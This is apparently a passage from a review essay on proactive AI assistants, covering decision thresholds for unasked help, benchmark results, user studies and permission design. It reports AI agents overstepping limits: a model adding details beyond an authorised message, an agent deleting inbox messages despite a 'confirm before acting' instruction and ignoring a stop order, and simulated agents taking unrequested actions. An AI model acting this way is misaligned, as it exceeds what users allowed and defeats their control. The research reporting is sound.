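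**Device-free places** spare bystanders from having to object, because the owner of the pub or clinic bans the devices. Staff can enforce a ban on camera glasses more easily than one on listening watches, which look the same whether or not they are listening. For watches, they would have to ban all recent models, including those that monitor a heart condition, or trust customers to switch the feature off. Siri Recap's location settings would make switching it off easier for a willing wearer. Such bans also don't protect bystanders on a train or in a friend's kitchen.

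**Automatic exclusion** would make the device ignore people who had not agreed. Siri Recap has a mild version of this, based on signals such as how long and how clearly someone speaks, but a barista near the wearer may speak long and clearly to someone else. According to a reviewer cited by Tangermann (2026) in *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation*, the feature does not learn its wearer's voice, to protect privacy, and so has trouble telling when the wearer is in a conversation. Learning that voice would probably help the device ignore strangers at the next table, but it would require storing more data about the wearer. It would not exclude Anna, who was in the conversation. Removing every voice but Tom's would protect her words, but it would leave him with half a dialogue, and his replies might still reveal her diagnosis.

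After two weeks of testing, MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026) concluded that the privacy measures already in place limited the feature's usefulness. Stricter exclusion would probably limit it further.

**Asking first** is the only one of these remedies that gives bystanders a choice. According to the digest on CalMatters, SB 1130 would require it in parts of a business where people reasonably expect privacy, with exemptions for hearing aids and similar devices. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objects in *Out, damned spot! Precautionary regulation could threaten the future of wearable AI* that making the same recording with a phone would not break the proposed law. That is a fair criticism of the bill's wording, although California's all-party consent rule already applies to phones that record confidential conversations.

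Asking works well at a dinner or a meeting, where the wearer knows who is present and can start the feature by hand. Tom could ask before the food came, and Anna could refuse, or agree and save her news for another day. Refusing has to be easy, though, and it may not be if Tom is her manager. Asking also can't work in a café, because the wearer can't ask every stranger there. The wearer can protect them only by leaving the feature off, and so loses anything worth remembering that it might have captured.

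## How does an assistant decide when to act unasked?

An always-on assistant has to decide repeatedly whether to interrupt. It can never be certain that its user wants help, so it will sometimes interrupt needlessly and sometimes miss a chance to help. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gave a rule for weighing these two mistakes against each other, and researchers on proactive assistants still cite it.

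Horvitz, then at Microsoft Research, illustrated the rule with LookOut, a program that helped people arrange meetings from their email. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from its wording how likely the user was to want their calendar. It had learned this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and kept learning from what the user did next. If the probability was high enough, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

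How high is high enough depends on what is at stake. Let B be the benefit of wanted help, meaning how much better off the user is with it than without it. Let C be the cost of unwanted help, meaning how much worse off the user is than if the program had left them alone. If p is the probability that the user wants help, speaking brings an expected gain of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × C. The program should speak when the gain is larger:

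pB > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and therefore

p > C / (B + C)

The right-hand side is the threshold that the chance of help being wanted must exceed. If wanted help does as much good as unwanted help does harm, the threshold is 50%. If the good is ten times the harm, the threshold falls to 9%. The phone's reminder about a dental appointment had a 25% chance of being useful, so the phone should give it only if a useful reminder does more than three times as much good as a needless one does harm.

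The threshold for acting also depends on the circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted offer does more harm when the user is deep in another task, which raises the threshold. If the user is in a hurry, missing a chance to help does more harm, and the threshold falls.

### One day of checks

In an invented example, an assistant checks on its user every six minutes for 16 hours, which makes 160 checks. The user needs help at 5% of them. The assistant's detector is right 90% of the time, both when the user needs help and when they do not. On an average day it produces these results:

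| | User needs help | User does not need help |
|---|---|---|
| Detector reports a need | 7.2 | 15.2 |
| Detector reports no need | 0.8 | 136.8 |

If the assistant spoke every time the detector reported a need, it would make 7.2 correct offers and 15.2 false alarms, so the user would want only 32% of its offers. The share is this low, even though the detector is right nine times out of ten, because there are 19 times as many moments when the user needs nothing, and each could produce a false alarm.

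Suppose wanted help gains the user 5 points and a false alarm loses them 1. The threshold is then 1/6, or 17%. Since 32% is above it, the assistant speaks about 22 times a day, for a net gain of 20.8 points (36 gained, 15.2 lost). If a false alarm loses the user 3 points instead, the threshold is 3/8, or 37.5%, and the assistant stays silent all day. Speaking would have gained the user the same 36 points but lost them 45.6.

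A better detector, right 95% of the time, would change the result again by making 7.6 correct offers and 7.6 false alarms. The user would want half of the offers, so the assistant could speak even in the case where an unwanted interruption does more harm.

This calculation treats every check separately, although the fifteenth false alarm of the day probably annoys people more than the first. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that repeated bad experiences also lead people to ignore suggestions or switch proactive features off. The 15 false alarms could therefore cause the user to miss the 7 useful offers as well.

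### Who sets the numbers?

Sensors can't measure B and C directly, so somebody has to choose them. LookOut came with default values, but users could enter their own or set the thresholds themselves. Whoever chooses the values decides how often people are interrupted. In the example, raising C from 1 to 3 cut interruptions from 22 a day to none, with the same detector and user. A hospital might reasonably set a low C for a fall detector, because a missed fall is serious. A company that earns more when people use its assistant more also has a reason to set C low, whether or not its users would agree.

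The rule leaves out privacy and autonomy unless someone adds a term for them, and an added term may not have the intended effect. The assistant monitors its user whether it speaks or not, so the loss of privacy is the same either way and cancels out when the rule compares the two. Suppose the user values not being monitored at 30 points a day. The threshold would still be 17% and the assistant would still speak 22 times, although its help is worth only 20.8 points and the user would be better off without it. The loss of privacy has to count in the earlier decision about whether to run the assistant at all.

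Any loss of autonomy would come from the unasked help itself, so it can affect the threshold. Whether such help does reduce people's control is a separate question. If each unasked intervention, even a useful one, bothers the user by 1 point, B falls from 5 to 4 and C rises from 1 to 2. The threshold becomes 33%, just above the detector's 32%, so the assistant goes silent. Tang and colleagues list manipulation, privacy exposure and irreversible actions among the risks of proactive help, but a designer who uses a rule like this one still has to decide how much weight to give each.

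### Asking and waiting

Horvitz added asking the user as a third option because a question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, though it does slightly less good than providing help the user wants.

In the example with the larger penalty for false alarms, suppose that asking first gains 4 points if the user wants help and loses 1 if they do not. The assistant should then stay silent when the probability that the user wants help is below 20%, ask when it is between 20% and 67%, and act without asking only when it is above 67%. At 32%, it should ask, whereas without that option it should stay silent. LookOut worked this way. If the user ignored its question, it waited, then apologised and disappeared. The higher its estimate of the probability that the user wanted help, the longer it waited.

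LookOut could also do less when it was unsure. If it could not tell which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week and let the user pick the day.

The basic rule compares speaking now with not speaking at all, so it does not easily account for waiting. Suppose a reminder is worth 3 points during a meeting and 5 points ten minutes later, when the meeting ends. Under the rule, the assistant should speak at once, because 3 points is better than none. But waiting is better even if there is a 20% chance that the later opportunity never comes, because 80% of 5 is 4. Horvitz handled timing separately. He measured how long people read a message before turning to their calendar, found that they took longer over longer messages up to a point, and had LookOut delay its offers accordingly.

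### Language models in place of the formula

LookOut had to recognise only one kind of need. A general assistant may meet thousands, and nobody can specify in advance how much good or harm acting on each would do. Many current systems therefore use a language model to decide whether to help, based on a description of the situation.

In *ProAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind for smart glasses. A phone tracks the wearer's movement, location and conversation. The glasses take a picture once a minute, or every five seconds when the wearer is moving or near somewhere like a shop or a station. A model that can interpret images describes the scene, for example that the wearer is in a store looking at headphones, and then decides whether the wearer needs help. If so, it uses tools such as a price comparison or a bus timetable. The researchers trained the model on situations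 that people had labelled as calling for help or not.

ProAgent has no explicit B or C, but it still has to trade missed needs against false alarms. Its designers and the people who labelled its training examples all influenced that balance. Before ProAgent shows advice, it checks whether successive pictures match closely enough to suggest that the wearer is looking at something rather than walking past. When Yang and colleagues relaxed this check, the system caught more needs but raised more false alarms. As Horvitz noted, anyone who sets a threshold by hand assumes some balance of benefits and drawbacks, even if they never write it down.

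A second check suppresses advice that repeats something the wearer has just seen. Without the two checks, ProAgent displayed nearly twice as many reminders, but its overall accuracy score barely changed, so a developer who looked only at that score could miss the extra interruptions.

To test ProAgent, 20 volunteers with an average age of 24 recorded 92 hours of their daily lives in five cities and marked the periods when they would have welcomed help. These periods lasted 2.8 minutes on average, so a delay of a few seconds did little harm. ProAgent was up to 27.7% more accurate about when to help than the systems Yang and colleagues compared it with. Many of its false alarms came from differences in personal preference. One volunteer wanted price comparisons for electronics but not for everyday goods, and others had no interest in the buses at a stop they were passing.

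The same 20 people then rated the help. More than 85% thought the timing was appropriate, 75% found the content useful, and 75% did not find it intrusive, with the rest neutral. About 85% said they would be willing to use the system in daily life. These results are encouraging, but the volunteers were judging help that the system had generated from their recordings, and advice about a shopping trip may seem less intrusive afterwards than it would have in the shop. Also, 90% of the volunteers had never used a proactive assistant.

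### How often do the models get it right?

*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants can carry out the whole process. Its test, Pare-Bench, has 143 tasks on a simulated phone. In one example, a user has a half-finished shopping list and a flatmate texts that they are out of soap, so the assistant should suggest adding soap. The assistant watches what the user does, can look things up, and must get the user's agreement before it changes anything. A second language model plays the user and is instructed to reject vague or mistaken proposals.

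When Nathani and colleagues published their results in April 2026, the best models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, succeeded in 42% of attempts. They were also inconsistent. Gemini completed 64% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 16% all four times.

The models differed more in how often they made proposals. Claude made one on 12.8% of turns, and the simulated user accepted 78% of them. GPT-5 made one on 28.1% of turns, and the user accepted 70%. Some proposals came too early, as when an assistant offers to schedule a meeting based on an email the user has seen only the first line of in a notification. The simulated user sought more information before deciding on 18% of Claude's proposals and 23% of GPT-5's. For Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a phone, the figure was 75%. This is a problem for privacy because small models could keep the data on the user's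 own device.

#### Newer models

Those models are now several releases old. In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent ones in October. They created 50 fictional people with email, calendars, chats and files, and stopped each of 400 scenarios at different moments to see what a model would do. Twenty human annotators then judged 8,000 responses, and could approve silence as well as help. The table gives the results for the five models that are not open-source, as percentages of each model's responses.

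| Model | Stayed silent | Acceptable | Too early | Did too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1% | 72.9% | 10.5% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.8% | 69.8% | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.6% | 65.3% | 21.4% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9% | 55.8% | 27.6% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.5% | 51.8% | 26.3% | 14.8% |

The best score, 73%, is not directly comparable with the 42% on Pare-Bench, where the assistant had to finish a task rather than just respond acceptably at one moment. Of the responses that annotators rejected, 61% came too early or went too far.

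The two best models stayed silent most often. At 623 moments where Pei and colleagues could compare Gemini 3.1 Pro with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.1 Pro intervened far more often. It gained 6 percentage points from extra interventions that annotators accepted, but lost 21 points by intervening when it should have stayed silent. Intervening less isn't always better, though, because in the same kind of comparison between two versions of the open-source model Qwen, the one that intervened more often scored 14 points higher.

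Looking things up before acting seems to help. Annotators accepted 59% of reminders when the model had read something in the person's files or databases, and 41% when it had not. But a model can find the relevant information and still exceed what the person authorised. In one scenario, the fictional person had authorised a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Claude Opus 5.5 found this restriction and still added a name, a place and a request about Saturday morning.

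Both tests probably make the assistant's job easier than it would be in real life, because each scenario contains a need that the assistant can discover. In the invented day, 95% of the checks had no such need, and those checks produced most of the false alarms. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios do not show how often needs arise in everyday use and leave out the cumulative effect of repeated interruptions.

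#### Good advice at the wrong time

An assistant can spoil a useful contribution by making it too soon. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) kept the message fixed and tested only its timing. They had 89 people chat in small groups about research or plans for a trip. Afterwards, the participants wrote factual messages that an assistant could usefully have added, such as hotel prices, and marked the best point for each message and the range of points they would have accepted.

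Wang and colleagues then gave 15 models the conversations one turn at a time. After each turn, a model had to decide whether to post the message, and it could not reverse its decision. On average, the models picked a turn that at least one participant considered ideal 19.0% of the time. They posted 46.4% of the messages before anyone in the group would have wanted them, and 1.0% too late for everyone. When the same models could read the whole conversation before choosing, they picked an ideal turn 57.8% of the time, so they were better at recognising a good moment in hindsight than at waiting for one.

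The models' written reasoning suggests why. In the cases where a model explained its decision to speak, 93% of the explanations gave only the message's relevance to the current turn as a reason, and 0.14% addressed whether speaking later might be better. The models were comparing speaking now with never speaking, which is the mistake built into the basic rule.

People who had not been in the conversations also found the live task difficult. They picked an ideal turn 23.7% of the time and were too early 39.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, picked an ideal turn 32.8% of the time. Even the participants all agreed on the best turn for only 30% of messages, though for 77% there was at least one turn that everyone in the group could accept.

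Assistants do worse when they must draw on more of the user's life. *MemoProAgent* (2026) describes a test that gives models video from the user's point of view and a year of the user's memories. They must notice, for instance, that the user is in a shop and has run out of something at home. No model scored above 15%. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) reports that in *Proactivity-Gym*, a set of simulations lasting several days, Claude Opus 5 scored 51.7% on timing and every other model scored below 20%.

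Training models to interrupt less can make them too quiet. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026) found that video assistants trained specifically for proactive help made fewer redundant comments but also stayed silent when users needed them. The paper suggests that their training may have contained too many examples of silence relative to speech.

### What happens when programmers get unasked help

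These tests measure whether help is appropriate. Researchers have also run several controlled studies with programmers to measure whether help lets people get more done. Programming is a demanding case because it requires long concentration, which a false alarm interrupts. It also suits these studies because the assistant can see the code and researchers can count how many automatic tests the code passes.

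*Need Help?* (2024) compared an ordinary chat assistant, which waited for questions, with three versions that also made unprompted suggestions. Programmers passed more tests with all three, with statistically significant increases of 11.6%, 12.1% and 18%, each with a margin of error of 5 or 6 points. Experienced Python programmers benefited about as much as less experienced ones. In one type of task, 33.3% of the programmers with proactive help added test cases to their code, compared with 13.3% of those without it. The extra tests may have helped them find mistakes, so some of the benefit may have come from better habits rather than faster work.

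*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared three programming assistants, each used by all 18 participants: one that responded only to prompts, a proactive one, and a proactive one that also showed where it was working and what it was doing. Proactive help made programmers more efficient than prompts alone, but it disrupted their work. The third design reduced the disruption and made people more aware of what the assistant was doing. Pu and colleagues still saw trade-offs in how much control programmers had, how far the code felt like their own, and how well they understood it.

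The two studies show that unasked help can be worth the interruptions, at least for short tasks with a clear goal. Programmers in an experiment have agreed on the goal beforehand. An assistant that follows someone around a supermarket or reads their messages to their sister also has to work out the goal, and it has no automated tests to check its guess.

### Behaviour is a poor guide to desire

Søraker and Brey (2007), in *Ambient Intelligence and Problems with Inferring Desires from Behaviour*, argue that this kind of inference rests on a mistaken theory of mind. Weiser's alarm clock, which treats restless rolling as a sign that its owner will soon want coffee, is designed on the assumption that a behaviour reveals a particular desire. Psychologists and philosophers have mostly rejected that view, known as behaviourism.

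Their counterexample is someone who reaches for a cup of coffee. The person may want the coffee, want only the cup, be moving it away from a child, or think it is tea. Someone else who wants coffee may leave the cup alone because they think it is too hot. People act on combinations of beliefs, fears and desires, and different combinations can produce the same movement.

Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an AI Act?*, make a similar point about today's assistants. The same living room calls for different behaviour if it belongs to a friend rather than the user. A camera can record the furniture, but the meaning of the situation depends partly on the person in it. Their model is conceptual, and they have not yet tested it.

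Horvitz's rule offers a partial answer, because it does not require certainty about what the user wants. If a restless night makes it likely enough that the owner will want coffee, the system can quietly ask. If the guess is wrong, the owner says no and goes back to sleep. The rule works well when mistakes do little harm, but much less well when the system acts on its guess by sending a message or spending money. It also depends on the probability being right for that person. Someone who tosses and turns every morning and never drinks coffee will get the wrong question every day until the system adjusts.

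Søraker and Brey expect such errors to fall unevenly. Gestures and facial expressions mean different things in different cultures, so a device designed around one culture's habits may misread people from another. Shared devices are also a problem. A television that has adapted to one viewer's tastes matches them less well after the rest of the family uses it, so it works best for people who watch alone.

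#### Can the system just ask?

When it is unclear what a user wants, an assistant can ask or let the user adjust the settings, but Søraker and Brey argue that a device people constantly have to correct is no longer unobtrusive, as it was designed to be. They add that many people never learned to program a video recorder and will probably adapt to the device instead of changing its settings. People who can change the settings will have more control over a shared system than those who can't.

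Language models have weakened the second objection, since people can now correct a device in ordinary speech. A ProAgent user can say they don't care about the buses at a particular stop, and the system will stop mentioning them there if it has understood correctly. Using such feedback reduced its false alarms by 5.8%. Søraker and Brey also assumed that these systems would be no more intelligent than most pets, which is no longer true. But their coffee example doesn't depend on that assumption, because an intelligent guest at the table could also misread why someone reached for the cup.

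Volunteers in the ProAgent study complained about rival systems that kept asking whether they needed help. They often saw the question itself as an interruption and preferred concrete information, such as when the next train would arrive. This suggests that Horvitz's assumption that asking does little harm when the user wants nothing can fail if the questions are frequent or vague.

Standing preferences, like permissions, would reduce the number of questions the assistant asks. Xuan and colleagues sort these preferences into five groups: when to interrupt, which subjects matter, how much the assistant may do alone, how it should phrase things, and how these preferences change from place to place. One person might want deliveries announced only after 6 p.m., while another might want the assistant to ask before any purchase over $50.

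A new assistant has none of this information, yet its early mistakes may be the ones that make people give up on it. Xuan and colleagues therefore trained theirs on the simulated daily lives of 1,000 invented people, to give it some initial information about how preferences vary, and then used simple feedback to adapt it to each real user. In a study with 34 people, participants more often preferred the personalised assistant's responses, and their satisfaction, trust and comfort increased over several sessions. However, they were responding to scenarios rather than using the assistant in their daily lives.

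An assistant that learns from experience also faces a difficulty that Søraker and Brey foresaw and called reciprocal adaptation. People who want a device to understand them start to behave in ways it can interpret, much as they use clear, exaggerated signals to train a dog. A wearer of ProAgent's glasses might discover that looking steadily at a product brings up its price elsewhere. They might then stare at things they don't want to buy, or look away quickly from things they like to avoid the advice. The assistant would then be learning from behaviour it had helped to produce.

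## Does unasked help reduce the user's control?

Someone who looks away from things they like so that their smart glasses won't comment on them has given up a little control to avoid being helped. Supporters of proactive assistance think it increases people's control overall, because handing over unimportant matters gives them more control over what matters to them.

In *Proactive Computing*, Tennenhouse (2000) gave two reasons why computers should not have to wait for commands. The first was the number of processors. Industry was about to install some eight billion that year, and only about 2% of them would go into the laptops, desktops and servers that people sat at. The rest would go into cars, robots, buildings and other objects, and nobody could supervise each one. The second reason was speed, since some systems, such as anti-lock brakes, have to react faster than a person can. Tennenhouse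 therefore wanted people "above the loop", setting policies and supervising but not approving each step.

Brey turned this into an argument that people gain control "by giving it away", because they can concentrate on more important decisions if computers take over the tedious ones. Tennenhouse left the problems of delegation, safety and accountability outside the scope of his article.

The argument is convincing for brakes, because the driver has already pressed the pedal and nobody would want to be consulted about each pulse. It is less convincing for personal assistants, which mostly handle decisions their owners have time to make, such as whether to move a lunch. The number of devices also matters less than it did in 2000, because an assistant like Muse can deal with many services while its owner instructs only the assistant. That saves the owner a great deal of work even if the assistant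 never starts anything unasked.

### Ways to gain and lose control

Brey describes three ways smart surroundings can increase people's control. They can make things easier to operate, like a stereo that starts playing at a snap of the fingers. They can give people detailed, personal information that helps them act more successfully. They can also do what people want without any effort on their part. Only the last requires unasked help, since people start the stereo themselves and can ask for information.

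He also describes four ways of losing control. A device may misread its user and do something unwanted. Even if it gets things right in the end, the user may have to negotiate with it and may feel pressure not to contradict a machine that supposedly knows them well. It may serve the interests of a company or an employer, which can lead it to steer the user covertly. Other people may use the data it collects to gain power over the user. The last two dangers do not depend on who starts the exchange. A speaker that orders batteries only when told to can still favour the seller that pays its manufacturer and record the purchase.

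More accurate inference would reduce mistakes, but Brey expects it to create another problem, because a very accurate system might reason in ways too complex to explain. If it inferred a desire that the user did not recognise, the user would have to distrust either the system or themselves. He argues that people who rely on such a system lose some control over their decisions even when it is right, because they have deferred to it. This seems too strong, since people often take a friend's word for what they would enjoy and still run their own lives, partly because they can ask the friend why and ignore the answer.

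Brey cites a proposal that smart objects should at least have a manual override. One of his examples is a car whose door won't open because the driver has stopped in a no-parking zone. An override would work well there because the driver notices the problem immediately and can still correct it, but it would not help someone whose assistant has already sent an email.

### The case for waiting to be asked

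A reactive assistant avoids some of these problems because the user has chosen to ask for help, what to ask for, and when. The request also limits what the assistant may do. If someone asks when the next train leaves and the assistant buys a ticket, the user can tell from the request that it went too far. When an assistant acts unasked, the user can compare its action only with its guess about what they wanted, or with a permission they may have given months before. Requests vary in how much they limit the assistant, though, and one like "Sort out my trip" leaves almost everything to it.

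People also seem to take help better when they have asked for it. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, had 761 Americans in full-time work imagine preparing a presentation for a client. In some versions they asked ChatGPT or a colleague for ideas, and in others the helper offered unprompted. They then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence." Unasked help threatened people's view of themselves more than requested help did, whether it came from the AI or the colleague. The difference was about 0.25 standard deviations for the AI and 0.8 for the colleague. It was smaller for the AI partly because people found requested help more threatening from an AI than from a colleague. Those who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help.

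These results concern self-esteem more than control, since an offer can make someone feel incompetent even if they can refuse it. People may also be more sensitive about a presentation that others will judge than about a train timetable.

The main weakness of waiting to be asked is that people cannot ask about something they have not noticed. In the first study in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026), 14 people explored a public dashboard of data on fatal police use of force in the United States while a researcher posing as an AI assistant sent them messages. One participant read a chart as showing that 70% of the incidents involved Black people, when the figure on the screen was 35%. That person had no reason to ask for help and might have repeated the wrong figure if the researcher had not corrected it.

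A manager who favours male applicants without realising it also won't ask the moral AI how to stop, which is why Savulescu and Maslen's design includes prompts. A prompt could increase the manager's autonomy if they believe in treating applicants equally but fail to. But this defence of unasked help depends on the system being right. A claim that they are biased is hard for the manager to check, unlike a claim that they misread a percentage, which they can check against the chart.

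### When the faculties needed to ask are failing

The case for unasked help is strongest for people whose memory or planning is in decline. London, Razin and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Issues in Near-Future Socially Supportive Smart Assistants for Older Adults*, consider users with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking less severe than dementia. To get a useful reminder from an assistant that acts only when asked, such a person must foresee that they will forget something, decide when the reminder should sound and what it should contain, and plan each step if the event involves several. Setting up the assistant therefore takes the abilities it is supposed to replace. Relatives can help, but some people have none nearby, and others feel that relying on them is an intrusion.

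A proactive assistant could take over this work, but it would have to judge what matters. London and colleagues give the example of an invented patient in her seventies whose doctor suspects diabetes and has urged her over several visits to see a dietitian. At this visit, the doctor orders blood tests and says she will need to see an eye specialist if her sugar is high. When the doctor then brings up sweets and healthier alternatives, the patient replies, "what do I have to lose?" She is agreeing to see a dietitian, although neither of them has mentioned one during the visit. An assistant that summarised only what they said would include the tests and the eye specialist but leave out the dietitian.

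Language models have improved a great deal since London and colleagues wrote this. A current one would probably recognise the agreement if it had notes from the earlier visits, but that would require a long record of the patient's medical conversations. The model would still have to decide which of many details to leave out, and the patient might not remember enough to notice a bad choice.

The patient could check the summary, but an assistant that has missed the agreement can't ask her about it. If it asks about every detail instead, checking may take as much effort as remembering would have. Saving a recording has a similar flaw, because she will replay it only if she suspects that something is missing. London and colleagues conclude that until an assistant is highly reliable, it may be better to leave complex tasks to the user, and that the required reliability should rise with the risk.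 They also argue that providers of such help should have a duty to put the user's interests first, as doctors do, because the user can't supervise them effectively.

London and colleagues also identify a less obvious loss of control. An assistant that works well at a quiet appointment may work badly at a crowded party. Someone who depends on it might gradually go to fewer parties because life is easier where the assistant works, even if parties matter more to them than appointments. The researchers suggest checking periodically whether the assistant supports the activities the person values most.

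These arguments rest on invented cases, without data from patients. The participants in Harari and Amir's experiments were workers with an average age of about 40, who may be more or less easily insulted by an offer of help than people who know their memory is failing. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) cites research linking a greater sense of control to better physical health and well-being in older adults. That is a reason to worry both about assistants that take over and about leaving people unable to manage their own affairs.

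### Six levels of initiative

An advice system can take several levels of initiative between waiting for a request and acting without telling the user. The table applies six of them to another example from London and colleagues. A patient plans breakfast with her daughter before a medical appointment, then learns that she must not eat for twelve hours beforehand. An ordinary calendar would not detect the conflict, because the two events do not overlap.

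| Level | What the assistant does | What the patient decides |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | Nothing unless she asks | Everything, if she notices the conflict |
| Signal availability | Shows a light, or asks if she is free to talk | Whether to hear about it |
| Suggest | Points out the conflict and proposes lunch | Whether and how to change the plan |
| Ask, then act | Offers to message her daughter, and waits for a yes | Whether to send the message |
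| Act and report | Moves the meal to lunchtime and tells her | Whether to change it back |
| Act silently | Moves the meal to lunchtime | Nothing, unless she spots the change |

The most important difference is between asking and reporting. At the first four levels, the breakfast doesn't change unless the patient agrees. At the last two, the change stands unless she objects, so a patient who is busy, confused or not paying attention ends up with whatever the assistant chose. Jung and colleagues propose that users should always be able to postpone, reject or modify what an assistant suggests. They can't do this if the assistant acts silently, and if it reports the change, they can do so only if the report arrives in time.

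In *Understanding User Perceptions of Proactive Smart Speakers* (2021), 13 people spent three weeks with a Google Home speaker modified to start conversations, and most preferred it to ask first whether they were available. By contrast, the volunteers who tested ProAgent's smart glasses disliked assistants that kept asking whether they needed help. A preliminary question may be more useful on a speaker because a spoken message is harder to ignore than a line of text on a pair of glasses.

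### Does asking first keep people in charge?

Asking permission did not make unasked help less threatening in Harari and Amir's second experiment, although companies often treat it as the main protection for users' control. In the experiment, 571 workers imagined that an AI tool in PowerPoint helped with their presentation. The tool either responded to a request, offered to help and waited for an answer, or announced that it had already drafted the slides. Workers found both the offer and the finished draft more threatening than requested help, by about a third of a standard deviation.

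Asking permission is still useful despite this result, because people who received the offer could refuse it, whereas those who received the draft already had it. But a company should not expect a confirmation button to stop users from minding the interruption.

A more serious question is whether people use their power to refuse. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of controlling an assistant that could spend money, send messages, delete things and read private information. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised it through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action. For the second group, an AI model reviewed the actions. The third group set a rule for each of four kinds of action: always allow,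 ask each time, or never allow.

The group that wrote its own rules had the weakest protection, blocking about 40% of the unrequested actions. The people who reviewed everything blocked 20 percentage points more, and the automatic reviewer blocked 14.5 points more. Participants in the rule-writing group wrote cautious rules, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140, but they often said yes when the assistant asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, they had personally approved 133.

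People who reviewed every action answered 18 questions and still blocked more than the rule-writers, who answered about 11, so tiredness from too many questions does not fit the results. Perhaps having set a rule made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger. Yan compared complete designs that differed in several ways, so the study can't identify the cause. It does show that a system can leave every important decision to its user and still do things the user never asked for.

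When an action needs permission, the system must also be unable to take it until the user agrees. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an AI agent to "confirm before acting" on her inbox. It started deleting messages anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A separate program can block an action until the user approves, so the safeguard does not depend on the agent following a written instruction.

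#### Whose instructions does it follow?

Yang and colleagues found that people's sense of control depends less on whether a machine acts by itself than on who directs it. They showed 21 people a video of a household robot and described four versions. The first was fully autonomous and could start chores without being told. The second learned chores from the user's demonstrations, then did them alone. The third was operated by a remote professional, and the fourth by the user. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much control, free will and responsibility they would feel with each.

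Users felt most in control of the robot they steered themselves. In the paper's statistical model, the robot they had taught scored only about 0.9 points lower on sense of control, even though it acted alone. The fully autonomous robot, which followed its manufacturer's program, scored 1.9 points lower than the self-steered one, and the robot a stranger operated remotely scored 2.0 points lower.

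The sample was small, nobody was older than 34, and participants only imagined owning the robots. The fully autonomous robot also differed from the taught one in two ways, because it followed someone else's program and could start chores unasked. Even so, the findings support part of Tennenhouse's case, that people can let a machine carry out a task and keep much of their sense of control if they have shown it what they want. Participants wanted more direct control when the risk was higher, such as when the robot prepared a snack for a child with allergies.

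### Letting users set the level

If people want different amounts of help, an assistant could let them choose. Khan and colleagues built one, called SpotMe, for people exploring the police dashboard. Every 15 seconds, it examined the last 30 seconds of screen activity, speech and mouse movements, then stayed silent, asked whether the user wanted help, or helped directly. Users could set a maximum level of help. If they set it to "ask", SpotMe could not help without permission. They could also separately switch off its access to the screen, speech or mouse, and block particular kinds of help. A log showed why it had spoken or stayed silent.

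After trying SpotMe, 16 people said which setting they would want on their own computer. Seven allowed direct help, four chose "ask", two chose silence, and three said it would depend on the situation. Those who allowed direct help did not want it constantly. One preferred it because answering a question each time would be "tedious and annoying", whereas they could ignore advice they did not need. People who chose "ask" wanted to finish their own thoughts first. One of the two who chose silence still wanted SpotMe to step in if they were "completely wrong".

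A single setting would therefore not suit everyone, or even one person all day. Some participants wanted more help with unfamiliar data and less once they knew the data. Harari and Amir recommend letting people set different levels for different tasks. An assistant could learn these preferences from users' reactions, but that can also reduce their control. One participant objected when an earlier negative comment seemed to make SpotMe stay silent, because they had meant the comment to apply only once.

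The log made SpotMe's silence easier to understand. Three participants had assumed that it was slow or was waiting for a question, and learned from the log that it had been deciding not to speak. But five could see what it had sensed and still not understand how it reached conclusions about them, such as that they were confused. This is a mild form of the problem Brey predicted, that people would have to trust inferences they couldn't follow.

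Some people wanted fewer interruptions but not less monitoring. Nine people left screen, speech and mouse access on, and four of those nine chose "ask" or silence. One liked the idea of SpotMe "observing, digesting, processing everything" so that it would already understand the problem when asked. That person controlled the interruptions but had chosen to be monitored all the time. They were using a researcher's computer for about 90 minutes, and might have chosen differently with their own messages on the screen.

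### Which level suits which decision?

**Acting silently** is defensible when the user has chosen the goal, mistakes are minor and easy to reverse, and reporting the action would be more trouble than the mistake. Adjusting screen brightness meets these conditions. Anti-lock brakes are a special case, because there is no time to ask and the driver has already decided to stop. Moving the breakfast does not qualify, because it changes an arrangement with another person and the patient could turn up at the wrong time.

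**Acting and reporting** suits routine tasks the user has authorised, such as paying the usual electricity bill, if the report comes in time for the user to correct a mistake. It also suits emergencies in which waiting would be worse than an unwanted action, such as a fall, if the user has authorised an ambulance call in advance.

Asking before acting is appropriate when an action spends a significant amount of money, makes a commitment to someone else, or can't be undone. Yan's results suggest that a yes-or-no question alone protects users poorly. The request should point out anything that goes beyond what the user originally wanted, and users should be able to forbid outright any actions they would never approve.

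**Suggesting** is best when the user should make the decision but may lack a fact. Correcting the misread chart gave the participant better information and left the conclusion to them. Interpretations need more caution. One SpotMe user switched off the system's interpretations because it felt "kind of risky" for an AI to tell them what to think about the data. Similarly, the moral AI could tell the manager unprompted that they had invited fewer women to interview than men with similar qualifications, but recommend whom to hire only if asked. This would leave the moral judgement to the manager, who may also need practice in making such judgements.

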